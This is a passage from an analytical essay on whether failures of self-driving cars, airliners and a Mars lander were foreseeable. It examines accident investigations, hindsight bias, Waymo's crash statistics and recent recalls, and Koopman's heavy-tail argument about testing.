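Cautious driving takes more time and road space. A 5-kilometre trip takes about five and a half minutes at 15 metres per second and more than eight at 10. Under RSS, a single lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 20 metres per second with 43-metre gaps can carry about 1,500 cars an hour. If the architect assumes both that the car in front brakes harder and that the car behind brakes less hard, the gap grows to 67 metres and the lane carries about 1,000. Human drivers would also move into the gaps, forcing the cautious car to fall back again. Taleb accepts that redundancy has a drawback and compares it to buying an option, but the drawback matters if passengers respond by choosing a faster and more dangerous way to travel.

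Fallbacks also add new ways for a system to fail. A monitor can raise a false alarm and stop a car on a motorway, and a remote assistant can send it past a school bus. People may also take more risks because they trust the protection. Nafday recalls that the *Titanic* had 16 watertight compartments and could supposedly float with four of them flooded, so its owners thought more lifeboats were unnecessary. Each fallback therefore needs its own hazard analysis, which can miss hazards that nobody imagined, the same problem the fallback was meant to address.

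Designers who are told to expect surprises also need to know when they have taken enough precautions. They can always make a car safer by adding another sensor, lowering its speed limit again or not driving it at all. Taleb says that his advice is about "what to avoid, no more". Nafday leaves the decision to engineers' experience and judgement. UL 4600 requires the total risk to be acceptable, but designers can't apply that standard without estimating how often losses occur.

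Engineers can partly prepare for surprises because they know far more about consequences than about rare causes. Data from thousands of ordinary crashes show how injuries depend on impact speed, whatever led to the impact. A designer can use these data to choose a driving speed at which even late detection of a hazard is unlikely to kill anyone, without having to predict what the hazard will be.

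That rule limits the harm from each collision but does not set an acceptable number of collisions, so the architect still has to measure the remaining risk. This is easier if a speed limit makes most possible crashes survivable, because more of the remaining risk then lies in events common enough to measure. As RAND's figures showed, test driving can establish a fleet's injury rate long before its death rate.

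## Were past failures unforeseeable? Evidence from accident investigations

People who rely on hazard analysis or automated search think designers could have foreseen most disasters, while those who design for surprise think even good analysis will always miss some. Accident investigations are the best evidence on this question because investigators can read test records and internal messages that outsiders never see.

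The five cases below date from 2008 to 2023 and do not describe machines now in service. The manufacturers of the two airliners changed the aircraft's software, Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, and the robotaxi company Cruise has closed. Both airliners had pilots on board, but software pushed the nose down without their command.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the car's software predicted where road users would go. The software assigned each one a goal based on its category. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would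 follow the lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but it could still predict that one would cross if it classified the person consistently and measured their speed.

It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it also discarded the record of her movement.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
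| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay before any hard braking |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

Uber had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. If a crash was unavoidable when the delay ended, the software did not brake hard to soften the impact. The design relied on a human operator to brake, and she was looking down towards her phone. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

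Uber knew that pedestrians cross roads away from crosswalks. Its trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for this, and operators told investigators they met such pedestrians "routinely" ("occasionally" in another passage of their report). The company also had evidence that operators were an unreliable backup. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, through infrequent checks of cabin video. In autumn 2017, it cut the crew of each car from two to one.

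Counting test miles would not have exposed the danger. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. By the 3/n rule, driving that far without a death could rule out only fatality rates above about 490 times the human average. Hazard analysis would have done much better, since "a pedestrian crosses where there is no crosswalk" is among the most obvious deviations a team could list. A search that varied the software's classification errors could also have exposed the loss of tracking history.

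Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. At that point the car was about 75 metres away and needed about 30 metres to stop once its brakes were fully on. Uber was clearly able to fix the software, though engineers working after a crash already know which flaw to fix.

### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

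The designers of the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 had planned for collisions. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car was programmed to pull over or stay put depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. This design assumed that the software could identify where the impact was.

The robotaxi's software inferred the point of impact from its tracking data just before contact. A human driver had hit a woman and thrown her into the robotaxi's lane less than a second earlier, and the robotaxi's laser sensors detected only her raised leg. The software therefore recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had struck her. It was designed to pull over after a side impact, so after stopping for about a twentieth of a second, the car drove another 20 feet with her underneath.

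A map error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. Cruise (2024) included Exponent's analysis in a filing with California's utilities regulator.

Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that Cruise staff used the terms "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking a pedestrian through such a collision. The exact sequence was strange, since it required a hit-and-run driver, a pedestrian who landed in the next lane, a poor view of her and a mistake in the map. But a person can end up under a car in much simpler ways, such as falling off a bicycle. A team using STPA has to ask when a pullover command would be dangerous,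 and could answer "when someone is under the car" without imagining the hit-and-run.

Measurement could also have helped, but only after someone had asked about this hazard. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. To rule out even a rate of one per 10 million miles by test driving, Cruise would have needed to drive 30 million miles without such a collision.

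Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman. Exponent concluded that it may not have been able to, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points to a calculation in Exponent's own analysis showing that braking the moment she entered the lane would have prevented contact. She was then 6.6 metres away and the car was moving at 8.2 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have stopped in 4.8 metres, so the brakes would have had to take hold within about 0.2 seconds of her entering the lane.

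They agree about the pullover. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise can therefore best argue that the first impact was unforeseeable, but the design flaw was in what the car did next.

### Qantas flight 72, 2008: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down. At least 110 of its 303 passengers and nine of its 12 crew were injured. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025) recounts that when the pilot pulled the stick fully back, the computers at first blocked the command.

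The aircraft had three units that measured its motion and the air around it. One had begun mislabeling its data, sending the value of one quantity under the name of another. Some of these values looked like a dangerously high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so the flight computers lowered the nose.

Airbus had built a filter against bad readings. According to FlightGlobal, the computers compared the values from all three units and, if they deviated significantly, held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds. However, a second spike that arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended could get through.

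*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report, states that this was the only known pitch-down from that cause in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. A 2,000-hour test programme would have had roughly a 1 in 14,000 chance of encountering one. The labelling fault had occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation. An ATSB interim report states that the other two cases did not upset the aircraft. One of them had happened on the same aeroplane in September 2006.

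An automated search could have found the gap quickly if testers had chosen the right variable. Suppose they had simulated two spikes and varied the interval between them from 0.1 to 3 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. Those thirty runs would have included the interval at which the filter failed, though the length of each spike also mattered. The hard part was imagining a unit that repeatedly sends brief, plausible errors. Of the five accidents, this one comes closest to having been unforeseeable.

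Investigators never identified what triggered the fault, but the remedy did not depend on understanding it. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records that Airbus redesigned the filter so that incorrect data from any one unit cannot affect it. A designer could have set that requirement at the start without imagining mislabelled data. Seat belts also protected people regardless of the cause. At least 60 seated passengers had theirs unfastened, and injuries were substantially more common and more severe among people who were unbelted or out of their seats.

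### Schiaparelli, 2016: a lander below the ground

Schiaparelli was a test lander the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), the lander's parachute opened normally at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour. The lander then swung so fast that its rotation sensor reached the top of its range and raised a warning flag.

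*ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports an independent inquiry's finding that, while the sensor's saturation flag was on, the guidance software treated the lander as turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate. The lander was actually swinging back and forth. The designers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. At an illustrative 150 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds would add about 2 degrees to the estimated tilt, while 1.1 seconds would add 165. The actual error was about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

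The software calculated the altitude by multiplying the distance the radar measured by the cosine of the tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a lander 3.7 kilometres above Mars would appear to be 3.6 kilometres below the surface. The software released the parachute, fired the engines for three seconds and shut them down. Schiaparelli fell for about 34 seconds and hit the ground at around 150 metres per second.

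Other people already knew much of what the designers needed to know. NASA's wind-tunnel tests and flights had shown that a parachute at supersonic speed can swing violently and change its area, and the inquiry cites a 2013 NASA conference paper on this. ESA's simulation left out the changes in area. Runs of the simulation before the flight had shown that rotation rates above 150 degrees per second were possible, but engineers did not study the worst cases around those rates. No one tested how the sensor behaved at the top of its range after the supplier delivered it.

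The simulation's model of the parachute was wrong, so more runs would not have helped. The engineers could have found the weakness through a hazard analysis of an incorrect tilt estimate, but they had considered only a faulty radar. When the radar data and the tilt estimate were inconsistent for more than five seconds, the software accepted the radar data but kept the false tilt, so it still calculated a negative altitude.

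The inquiry recommended simple checks, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. An altitude check like the one that could have saved the Mars Polar Lander would not have been enough here, because the altitude reading itself was false. A useful plausibility check therefore has to compare a reading with physical limits or an independent measurement.

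### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: pilots who would react in time

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018, a false reading triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A false reading also triggered MCAS repeatedly on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people.

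Boeing had considered an unwanted activation of MCAS, but its safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator trials had moved the tail surface but had not reproduced the sensor failure that caused it to move on the accident flights. That failure also set off several alarms at once, which competed for the pilots' attention.

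Boeing had written warnings. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and that Boeing's records rated the result of such a slow response as catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

The most recent warning came the day before the first crash, when the same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault. Its crew, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moved the tail surface and landed safely. Someone who trusted Boeing's assumption that pilots would cope could have read that flight as confirmation.

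A stress test that included a false sensor reading and all the alarms it triggers would have checked the assumption directly. Boeing's redesign also limited the damage from other causes. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each event and cannot overpower the pilots' controls.

### What kind of surprise each accident was

The table uses Aven's three types of black swan and takes the design team's point of view.

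| Accident | Closest type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Unknown known | Uber's trainers and operators dealt with such pedestrians, but the driving software gave them no goal |
| San Francisco | Judged negligible | Cruise provided for staying put after some collisions, but relied on the software to recognise them |
| Qantas 72 | Unknown unknown | Nobody is known to have predicted repeated spikes from mislabelled data |
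| Schiaparelli | Unknown known | NASA knew how violently such parachutes can move |
| 737 MAX | Judged negligible | Boeing assessed the failure and assumed that pilots would correct it |

The San Francisco entry is tentative because the published documents do not show what Cruise's hazard analysts wrote before the crash. Classifying the Uber case as an "unknown known" is also generous, since the people who knew about the pedestrians worked for Uber. Under Haugen and Vinnem's narrower definition, only Qantas 72 could qualify as a black swan.

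### The case that organisations failed

On one reading of these reports, the knowledge existed in nearly every case, but the organisation failed to use it. The sociologist Barry Turner argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters have an incubation period, in which events that contradict an organisation's beliefs accumulate without changing them. In her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, Diane Vaughan described how engineers gradually came to accept damage to the booster seals as normal after repeated safe flights, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

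Uber fits both accounts. It had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. When it caught operators using phones, it treated each case as an individual offence and retrained or dismissed the operator, while its cars still depended on one person's attention. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and traced several contributing causes to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, a mailing-list thread (Squair, 2018), also points to an internal memo, written shortly before Herzberg's death, that criticised safety practices in the self-driving programme.

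Schiaparelli's main contractor wrote the mathematical model of the rotation sensor. The investigators thought that the sensor's supplier should have written the model, and that the supplier had to validate it in any case. Better communication between the companies would have corrected the 15-millisecond assumption without any new science.

This explanation has a weakness when it rests on a single organisation. The NTSB investigated Uber after the fatal Tempe crash but did not examine a matched group of rivals that had not had a fatal crash, so its report cannot show how much worse Uber's safety culture was than theirs. The operator in the crash had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. If she had looked up a few seconds earlier, Uber might have seemed like a normal company.

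Charles Perrow proposed a rival organisational theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that where parts interact in complex ways and trouble spreads quickly, some accidents will happen however well people manage the system. Qantas 72 comes closest to such an accident, because a rare data fault got past a filter that had worked for millions of hours.

### The case that hindsight misleads

Knowing the outcome of an event makes that outcome seem more likely. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told that the British had won rated a British victory as much more probable than people who were not told the result. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the outcome did not remove the effect.

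In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments about precautions. They asked one group whether a city should pay to guard against a flood, and another group, told that a flood had happened, whether the city had been negligent not to. Three-quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution, but a majority of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it. Like the second group, accident investigators always judge decisions after learning the outcome.

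Accident investigations also seldom count the similar warnings that did not lead to an accident. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road safety regulator's investigation of Cruise, gives a rough idea of how many there can be. Cruise identified 1,113 reports that involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of them ended in a collision and three in an injury, or about one collision for every 220 conflicts. The reports varied in seriousness, and most of them probably had nothing to do with pulling over after an impact.

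Uber's record looked even less alarming. Its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and no test car hit a person.

Tolker-Nielsen writes that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely and nobody would have found the other root causes. Investigators also found a sign error in the guidance software that did not contribute to the crash. Many successful missions may carry similar flaws, so finding one after a failure does not prove that it stood out beforehand. The inquiry also concluded that ESA did not miss a chance to find the parachute problem when it cancelled a high-altitude drop test, because the test would have been too slow to reveal it.

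Jones uses Taleb's point about explanations after the event to warn that if reviewers settle on too simple an explanation, the real cause remains and the accident can happen again. In the Tempe crash, the operator was watching her phone, but a company that stopped at that explanation would have kept the software that discarded Herzberg's movements.

The low success rate of warnings justifies inaction only if acting on them is expensive. If an engineer needed two hours to review each of Cruise's 1,113 pedestrian conflicts, the full review would take about 2,200 hours, a little more than one person's working year. Cruise, with a fleet of 950 vehicles, could have afforded that, though it could not have halted the fleet after every conflict. Rejecting negative altitudes and comparing two sensors that an aircraft already has are also inexpensive. To justify precautions like these, a designer needs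 to know only that a failure is possible and would be severe, so hindsight bias about its probability matters less.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from describing the same event at two levels of detail. Designers could have predicted that a sensor would send false data, or that a car might move with someone beneath it, even though hardly anyone could have predicted a 1.2-second interval between spikes or a pedestrian thrown from one car to another. Designers could act on the broader descriptions, which strengthens the organisational reading. But a description as broad as "something goes wrong with a sensor" fits almost any accident and gives a designer little guidance.

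### Evidence that would separate the two readings

A hazard list dated before an accident would be better evidence of whether the accident was foreseeable than any reconstruction afterwards. The list has to be specific enough to suggest a precaution and has to rank its entries, because a list of 10,000 hazards will contain almost everything. Suppose five projects had each ranked 200 hazards, and in four of them the later accident was among the top ten. If the rankings were no better than chance, this would happen about once in 33,000 times. If the accidents were instead scattered evenly through the lists, there would be a much stronger case that they seemed foreseeable only in hindsight.

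The five cases offer only fragments of this kind of evidence. The evidence is strongest for Boeing, because its simulator result and the engineer's email both concerned the failure that later killed people. Uber's training before the crash covered the hazard of encounters with jaywalkers, whereas the internal memo was a complaint about safety practices. ESA had simulation results and could have read NASA's paper. For Qantas 72, the evidence is one earlier data fault that did no harm. Exponent's analysis and the law firm's report in Cruise's filing both excluded Cruise's wider safety processes, so they do not show whether its analysts had ever listed a person under the car as a hazard.

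Researchers could also test foresight directly by giving engineers the design documents of several projects, with any sign of an accident removed, and asking which hazards need attention first. If the engineers identified the eventual causes more often than chance, that would show the information was usable at the time. The projects without accidents would show how many false alarms the same engineers raised, which researchers cannot learn from investigating single disasters. Companies would need to release hazard analyses from systems that never failed, and regulators could make this easier by requiring a dated copy before a machine goes into service.

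## Does experience use up the surprises? Evidence from robotaxi fleets

Unlike investigators studying a single disaster, a robotaxi company can change its software after something goes wrong and check whether it happens again, because it has thousands of similar cars driving the same streets every day. If engineers can remove each surprise after it happens once, a fleet should meet fewer surprises as its mileage grows. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven far enough for outsiders to start testing this idea.

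### The case for learning from the fleet

A robotaxi company can apply what it learns from a mistake to every car it owns, whereas other drivers rarely benefit when a human driver learns from one. In October 2025, Waymo's engineers worked out why its cars were driving past stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company then updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

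A fleet also meets rare situations much sooner than any one person does. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, noted in October 2025 that Waymo's software had passed 100 million miles of driving that July and was adding about 2 million a week. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year covers 600,000 miles in 50 years. A situation that this driver meets once in those 50 years would come up about three times a week in Waymo's fleet.

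Developers don't expect to meet every oddity in advance, so they train general driving models on very broad data, including scenes from world models (neural networks that generate realistic traffic). They hope the software will handle things it has never seen, just as a person who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still steers round it. They can also argue that lists of incidents are biased against them, because nobody files a report when a robotaxi avoids an obstacle.

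Koopman recalls that the industry began with the theory that enough data would eventually capture every edge case. He thinks companies have since learned that there are too many. But he accepts that they only ever needed to catch enough for the remaining risk to be tolerable. He believes reaching that point is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest figures, from September 2026, cover 271 million miles without a human driver. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) adds that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists. CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*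 (2026) reports a larger reduction for serious crashes.

A reduction of 841 crashes, or 82 per cent, implies about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. With 185 events, chance makes Waymo's rate uncertain by about 14 per cent in either direction, which is too little to explain the difference.

The human benchmark is a bigger source of doubt. It works out to about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, nearly five times the national figure of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles that RAND used. Waymo's rate of about 0.68 is only slightly below the national figure. A higher benchmark is reasonable because Waymo drives mostly in dense cities and police reports miss many minor injuries, but the size of the claimed improvement depends on which benchmark is used.

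Other comparisons give similar results. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, Kusano and colleagues, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025) found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse than for human drivers over 56.7 million miles. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, covered about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The headline of CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin is an exception. Overall, Waymo's cars very probably crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

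The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles of driving would cause about three deaths on average. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be slightly short of the 275 million miles that RAND's method requires.

The human rate counts every death in a crash, whoever caused it, and Waymo's cars have been involved in at least two such deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another vehicle. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit them. Two deaths in 271 million miles give an upper limit on the death rate of about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate. Neither crash suggests that Waymo's cars are dangerous, and a national average is a poor comparison for city driving.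 But mileage alone cannot yet show whether the cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers.

Average crash rates also don't show whether surprises become rarer as a fleet gains experience. A fleet could crash less often than human drivers and still encounter new kinds of problems at the same rate every month.

### Koopman's heavy-tail arithmetic

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles on average. The developer drives a billion test miles and fixes every surprise that occurs.

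| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds that testing reveals | All, about ten times each | About 1 per cent |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

Testing produces about 1,000 surprises in both worlds. With 100,000 kinds of surprise, nearly all of those 1,000 are different, so the developer makes about 1,000 repairs and leaves 99 per cent of the kinds unrepaired. The distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to about 1.01 million.

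Real traffic probably produces a mixture of common and rare surprises. Suppose that half the surprises come from 100 fairly common kinds and half from 100,000 very rare ones. The first billion miles would remove nearly all the common kinds and double the distance between surprises to about 2 million miles. The second billion would increase that distance by only about 1 per cent. A company that extrapolated from its early progress would therefore greatly overestimate its later progress.

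Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that a heavy tail of surprises could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety just by test driving and fixing failures as they occur. A car would also need to recognise when it had met a surprise and stay safe while uncertain.

The arithmetic assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. General driving models might help most here. If each repair also enabled the car to handle 49 related kinds of surprise, with no overlap between repairs, 1,000 repairs would remove half of the 100,000 kinds and double the distance between surprises. But Koopman's example also assumes, in developers' favour, that every repair works and that no software update creates a new fault. Waymo's recent recalls provide evidence on both assumptions.

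### School buses

For a company that owns its whole fleet, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive. Press reports of Waymo's recalls give conflicting figures, so these dates and vehicle counts come from filings with NHTSA or from articles that quote them:

| Subject | Date | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, recall | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 |
| Flooded roads, recall | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 |
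| Freeway construction zones, recall | 12 June 2026, amended 2 July | 3,871 |
| School buses, query into the earlier fix | 6 November 2026 | 2,895 |
| Closed freeway lanes, recall | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 |
| Manual traffic control, recall | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 |

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that the November recalls covered 3,871 vehicles, which is the figure from June. Quartz (2026) dates the June recall to 17 June, when NHTSA disclosed it, while NHTSA says the company reported it on 12 June.

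Waymo told NHTSA in a filing that one of its own software updates caused the school-bus fault. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

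In Koopman's example, the number of remaining surprises can only fall, but here routine engineering work added one. The ability to update every car at once helped distribute the repair, but it had also let the faulty update reach most of the fleet within weeks.

The incidents continued after the November 2025 fix. Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses and asked the company to stay off the roads when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it would comply.

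A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the last cars received the update. The total number of incidents is confidential. A query is a request for information, so NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. Waymo says that it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although schools close for much of the summer and police do not cite every violation.

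At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to remote assistance to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The updated software was meant to make the car wait, and the car did wait, but the human fallback then failed. The incident could count as the old school-bus problem or as a new problem with remote assistance.

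Koopman treats the school bus case as a warning that retraining may not work. He cites a *WIRED* report that Austin's school district tried to help train the cars, without success. He suggests this may be because some companies now use a single neural network for the whole driving task. If such a network learns the wrong behavior, engineers may struggle to find training data that corrects it.

### Closed freeway lanes

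Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under active construction. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

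Waymo took its cars off freeways, began updating them on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

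On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed another recall.

By then, the company had tried to solve the problem three times:

| Measure | What happened next |
|---|---|
| After 19 April: better awareness of freeway closures and response to them | Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May |
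| From 16 June: software to recognise construction zones, give them more priority and slow down | Eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November |
| 6 November: an update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | Three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November |

In the last three cases, the lanes were again "marked with cones", according to the filing quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, so the same kind of mistake had returned. The updates may still have helped, since nobody outside Waymo knows how many closed lanes its cars avoided or how many freeway miles they drove. But the raw count fell only slightly, from 13 entries in 38 days in the spring to 11 in 40 days in the autumn.

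Waymo says the cars entered closed lanes in unusual circumstances. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that the company reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy. In a statement that Wilkins quotes, Waymo described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology.

None of the 11 entries led to a collision, but that is weak evidence that such entries are safe. If each entry carries the same independent risk of a collision, this record rules out only risks above about 24 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A much smaller risk would still be unacceptable to people working in the closed lane.

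### Flooded streets

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict its service on faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent remedy.

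This was a sensible response, but the cars had not learned to handle floods. Waymo had narrowed the operational design domain so that the cars would encounter fewer floods. This works only as well as the company can predict where water will collect.

A storm tested that on 18 November. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo in San Francisco that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Another became disabled elsewhere in the city, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it paused again the following Monday, this time before the bad weather arrived.

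The April restrictions applied to faster roads, so the events on city streets do not show that they failed. The car on Oak Street stayed out of the water, as a cautious designer would want, but it stopped where other drivers needed to pass. By the second storm, Waymo had learned to suspend the service earlier, which protects people from flooded robotaxis but leaves the driving problem unsolved.

### Rare events or common ones

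Most of these situations were not rare. School buses stop on American streets every school day, and road crews regularly use cones to close freeway lanes. The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could have known about them beforehand. Floods are less frequent, but forecasters often warn of them. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would probably encounter each of these situations even if the distribution of events had no heavy tail.

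NHTSA reasoned similarly in its October 2025 notice. It had opened its investigation after a single school-bus incident, but because Waymo's cars drove so many miles each week, it thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Koopman would still call them edge cases, because in his view any mistake without an equipment fault means the car was under-trained for the situation. An edge case may also be a new combination of familiar things, such as his example of a person holding a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding up the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Software that recognises people, poles and stop signs could still confuse the two situations.

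Waymo's filings suggest a similar problem. The cars stopped for the school buses and detected the flood water, but then drove on when they should have stayed put, so better object recognition would not have been enough. With the buses, the software prioritized keeping out of another vehicle's way, and on the freeway it sometimes prioritized avoiding other hazards. Each goal was reasonable, but the designers had not correctly decided which should take priority.

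A team using STPA could have looked for such conflicts before the fleet encountered them. It would have had to ask when moving out of a bus's way could be dangerous, and an obvious answer is when children are crossing in front of a stopped school bus.

The best candidate for a rare combination of events involves manual traffic control. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Officers often direct traffic but are less often obstructed at the wrong moment. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. It is too early to know whether the update has worked.

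These cases therefore give little support to Koopman's claim that the tail contains an enormous number of rare events. They are stronger evidence against the idea that each surprise happens once and is then fixed across the whole fleet. Waymo needed several attempts even for common situations in which the correct behaviour was clear.

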